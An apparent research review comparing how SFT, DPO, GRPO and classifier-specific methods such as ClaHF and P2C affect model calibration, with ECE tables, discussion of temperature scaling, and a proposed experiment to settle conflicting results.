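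A model trained on human preferences favours the preferred answer more strongly than people do. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) call this "preference collapse" in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. They argue that it carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model settles on one option whether or not it is right.

Reinforcement learning can produce good calibration if the reward favors it. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B to state the probability that disrupting a gene would have a strong effect on cells. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which is highest on average when the model states the true probability. ECE was 3.8 points with PPO but 29.2 with GRPO.

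The cause was GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose the true chance is 70 per cent and the model guesses 70, 80 and 90 per cent in equal numbers:

| Guess | Average advantage without the division | With the division |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.06 | −0.54 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.44 |

When the effect doesn't occur, the guess of 90 per cent gets a much lower reward than the others. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, which is large in that case, so the penalty shrinks and training favours the overconfident guess. Without the division, GRPO's ECE fell to 3.6.

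Xie and colleagues rewarded only correct answers. With or without the division, such a reward doesn't train a model to express its uncertainty accurately, so their result doesn't apply to every kind of reinforcement learning. However, this remedy doesn't transfer directly to classifiers, because the gene model wrote its confidence as its answer, whereas a classifier's confidence is the probability of its label.

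### Qwen3 was overconfident from the start

The next table sorts the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ by the model's confidence and divides them into ten equal groups. Each cell gives accuracy and then average confidence, in per cent:

| Group | Before training | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident | 55 / 94 | 58 / 61 | 58 / 97 | 60 / 97 |
| Second | 65 / 100 | 75 / 76 | 76 / 100 | 72 / 100 |
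| Fifth | 88 / 100 | 95 / 93 | 93 / 100 | 94 / 100 |
| Most confident | 100 / 100 | 99 / 99 | 95 / 100 | 99 / 100 |

Before the experiment, Qwen3 assigned nearly every answer a confidence close to 100%. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the GRPO stage at the end of the model's original training. SFT largely corrected the overconfidence, while DPO and GRPO left it in place.

If a model is almost 100 per cent confident in every answer, its ECE is close to its error rate, however the researchers choose the bins. After DPO, the model got 10.8 per cent of the BoolQ questions wrong and had an ECE of 10.5. DPO and GRPO therefore lowered the average ECE mainly by reducing the number of mistakes, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. They also write that the two methods "degraded confidence reliability", but compared with the starting model, only DPO's AUROC got worse. The experiment shows that SFT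 can correct a model's overconfidence and that DPO and GRPO, with these settings, don't.

The loss functions help explain the difference. Cross-entropy produces the largest gradients on confident mistakes, while DPO starts by giving every pair the same gradient weight, only 0.025 when β is 0.05. DPO also measures every change against the overconfident reference model, so it doesn't train the model to be less confident in general.

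Some of DPO's low AUROC may come from the measurement. When the model judged its own free answers, Xie and colleagues looked at only the 20 most likely tokens and assigned all others a probability of zero. If they did the same for labels, then whenever a rejected label fell outside the top 20, the other label would have a confidence of exactly one. Many answers would then tie, and ties between right and wrong answers pull AUROC towards 0.5.

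Extreme confidence makes thresholds less useful in practice. In one test, the model looked up a trivia question only if its confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it looked up from 25 to 31 per cent for the original Qwen3, and from 2 to 84 per cent after SFT. A moderator who wanted to review the least certain half of a classifier's decisions would have trouble doing so with the original model.

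Not every chat model starts out this way. GLM-4, another model in the same study, had an ECE of 1.6 to 8.6 points on the four label tasks with no further training. Xiao and colleagues deliberately chose four poorly calibrated models for their tests, after finding that the official Llama 3.1 was decently calibrated. These studies therefore provide little evidence of how often preference training makes confidence less reliable.

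### How much of ClaHF's gain is better calibration?

ClaHF's classifiers began as pretrained models with a new classification head, so any overconfidence in their labels came from the SFT stage. That stage ran for ten epochs, while the SFT that corrected Qwen3's confidence ran for about one and a half.

A classifier's ECE can also fall because it gets more answers right. If it is overconfident throughout and its confidence doesn't change, each extra point of accuracy removes a point of ECE. The last column shows how much of ClaHF's improvement this could explain:

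| Dataset | Average fall in ECE | Share that higher accuracy could explain |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 1.96 | 13% |
| SST-5 | 1.78 | 87% |
| Emotion | 0.94 | 65% |
| SST-2 | 1.70 | 40% |
| MRPC | 1.21 | 76% |
| CoLA | 1.92 | – |
| Devign | 3.33 | 26% |
| BigCloneBench | 1.20 | 33% |

Higher accuracy could explain most of the fall on three datasets, but on AG News and the two code datasets the confidence itself must have changed. ClaHF's target, which adds two models' scores, doesn't predict that change.

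The order of the wrong labels can't be the main reason either. ECE fell by an average of 1.87 points on the five two-class datasets, which have only one wrong label and so no order, and by 1.56 on the other three. In the test of each loss on Emotion, SFT had an ECE of 6.75. Ranking only the correct label above the rest lowered it to 5.98, and adding the order of the wrong labels lowered it to 5.06. But without the value loss, a technical detail of PPO, ClaHF with both rankings scored 5.67. The value loss therefore accounts for 0.61 points, about two thirds of the 0.92 points from adding the order.

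Some of the SFT figures are also hard to reconcile with the usual ECE formula. Confidence can't exceed 100 per cent, so a classifier that is overconfident in every bin can't have an ECE above its error rate. Yet after SFT, four of the five models have an ECE above their error rate on AG News. OPT, for example, got 6.2 per cent of the articles wrong but had a reported ECE of 9.6. These models may have been badly underconfident on some articles, but that would be strange after ten epochs on hard labels and would contradict the claim that SFT makes classifiers overconfident. Or Xu and colleagues, who don't describe their bins, may not have weighted them by size, so that a handful of unusual articles counted as much as thousands of ordinary ones.

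That uncertainty affects the comparison with P2C, whose RoBERTa classifiers were much better calibrated after plain SFT:

| Dataset | SFT in the P2C study | SFT in the ClaHF study | ClaHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 3.6 | 11.8 | 8.4 |
| Emotion | 4.0 | 7.2 | 6.8 |

On both datasets, ClaHF's finished classifier has a higher ECE than the classifier Kim and colleagues started from. ClaHF may well have started from an overfitted baseline and only partly repaired it. The number of epochs alone can't explain the difference, since Kim and colleagues trained for 20 epochs, though at half the learning rate. The two studies may have used different test sentences for CoLA, but for Emotion they describe the same split, with 2,000 test tweets. They may also have calculated ECE differently on both datasets.

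### Do the comparisons improve P2C's confidence?

The evidence for P2C is stronger on calibration than on accuracy. The 3.1-point gap in ECE between human comparisons and extra labels is more than twice the largest standard deviation between runs, while the gap in accuracy was well below that. The extra labels barely changed calibration from the ECE of 9.25 that SFT had with the original 7,500 labels.

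There is also a plausible reason for the improvement, since P2C's consistency term acts directly on the classifier's confidence.

But comparisons from GPT-3 and from votes gave ECEs of 6.64 and 6.75, close to the 6.09 from people, so the extra heads and penalties may explain much of the improvement here too. The classifier's probabilities also moved only slightly towards the annotators' votes on disputed texts. The average total difference between probabilities and votes was 0.878 with extra labels and 0.828 with human comparisons, on a scale from 0 to 2.

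Kim and colleagues did compare P2C with simpler ways of softening predictions. The table shows ECE with GPT-3's comparisons:

| Training | CoLA | Spam | Hate speech | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.6 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| Label smoothing | 4.6 | 1.1 | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| Penalty for low entropy | 4.5 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| CS-KD | 4.1 | 1.1 | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| P2C | 2.8 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

P2C was best or tied for best on every dataset, but its lead was small. A penalty for low entropy, which just discourages confident predictions, matched it on Emotion and came close on hate speech.

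Label smoothing made calibration worse on two of the four datasets. With smoothing of 0.1, the label for a positive film review becomes 0.9 for "positive" and 0.025 for each of the other four grades. Every review labelled positive gets this same target, whether it is a rave or mixed, so smoothing can make a classifier's confidence too low on easy texts while leaving it too high on hard ones.

### Temperature scaling

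Temperature scaling is an even simpler remedy, because it leaves the trained classifier alone. It divides all the scores by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax:

probability of class k = exp(score of k / T) / sum of exp(score / T) over all classes

Doubling the five scores for the dragging plot raised the probability of "positive" from 0.64 to 0.86. Dividing the doubled scores by a temperature of 2 brings it back to 0.64. In temperature scaling, the developer chooses the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled texts kept out of training. The label with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy can't change. With two classes, the order of the texts by confidence also stays the same, so temperature scaling can't improve AUROC.

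None of the three main studies tested temperature scaling, and only Kim and colleagues tested label smoothing. The lack of a temperature scaling test matters most for ClaHF, which reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by only about 14 to 36 per cent compared with supervised fine-tuning, depending on the dataset. Xiao and colleagues found that temperature scaling reduced ECE by 42 to 60 per cent on multiple-choice questions similar to those used to fit it. Their models had learned from preferences about chat answers, so the percentages may not carry over to ClaHF's classifiers.

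A temperature fitted on one kind of text may not suit another. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted a temperature on general questions and answers and tested it on multiple-choice questions. ECE rose for two models, in one case from 17.8 to 25.1, and fell for the other two. A film-review classifier's temperature can be fitted on held-out film reviews, so this is a problem mainly if the texts it classifies later change.

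### When SFT helps and when it hurts

Jin and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues tested the same four models, and their results for fine-tuning on answers contradict each other. Both call the method calibration-aware fine-tuning, although the version that Xiao and colleagues report is ordinary SFT on the correct letter, without an explicit calibration term. The table shows ECE on multiple-choice questions like those in training:

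| Model | Original, Xiao | Fine-tuned, Xiao | Fine-tuned, Jin | Temperature scaling, Jin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu | 19.5 | 2.4 | 24.1 | 2.2 |
| Vicuna | 14.2 | 3.8 | 23.9 | 2.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 15.6 | 5.4 | 23.7 | 5.9 |
| Mistral | 20.1 | 6.5 | 24.5 | 5.6 |

The amount of training probably explains the contradiction. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by only 1 to 4 points in the earlier study and by 5 to 12 in the later one, so the later models had changed much more. Xiao and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained on the wording of the questions as well as the answers. Accuracy reached 90 per cent, but calibration was poor unless they added a loss term that penalised miscalibration.

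This resolves much of the original conflict. A small amount of SFT corrects an overconfident model, because cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Once the model fits nearly all its training labels, few mistakes remain, and the same loss keeps raising its confidence. Xie and colleagues measured SFT at the first stage. The SFT models that ClaHF and P2C improved on had probably reached the second stage, after 10 and 20 epochs respectively.

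A strong pull towards a reference model preserves the starting model's confidence, whether reliable or not. ClaHF's low learning rate may have kept its classifiers close to a moderately overconfident starting model, while DPO and GRPO started from a model that was nearly certain of every prediction. The methods also learn from different kinds of comparison, and no study has varied these factors separately.

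### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive test would train the same model with each method, once from a pretrained version and once from a version already sharpened by reinforcement learning. The dataset should have many votes per text and a large test set. P2C's test set had only 720 sentences. At that size, even a perfectly calibrated classifier with similar accuracy would show a calibration error of about 4 points by chance, measured with ten equal bins. With 10,000 sentences, the error would fall to about 1 point.

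Researchers should compare SFT stopped at several points, SFT on vote shares, label smoothing, ClaHF, DPO on label pairs, and P2C with both real and shuffled comparisons. They should then fit a separate temperature for each classifier on the same held-out texts. They should report ECE with identical bins before and after this step, along with accuracy, AUROC and cross-entropy on the test set.

If SFT with a fitted temperature matched ClaHF, reinforcement learning would be using much more computation to get the same benefit as adjusting one number. If DPO stayed well calibrated when it started from the pretrained version, the poor result in Qwen3 would be due more to that model's earlier training than to preference training. If P2C kept its lead over vote shares after temperature scaling, but lost it when the comparisons were shuffled, its advantage would come from the comparisons themselves.
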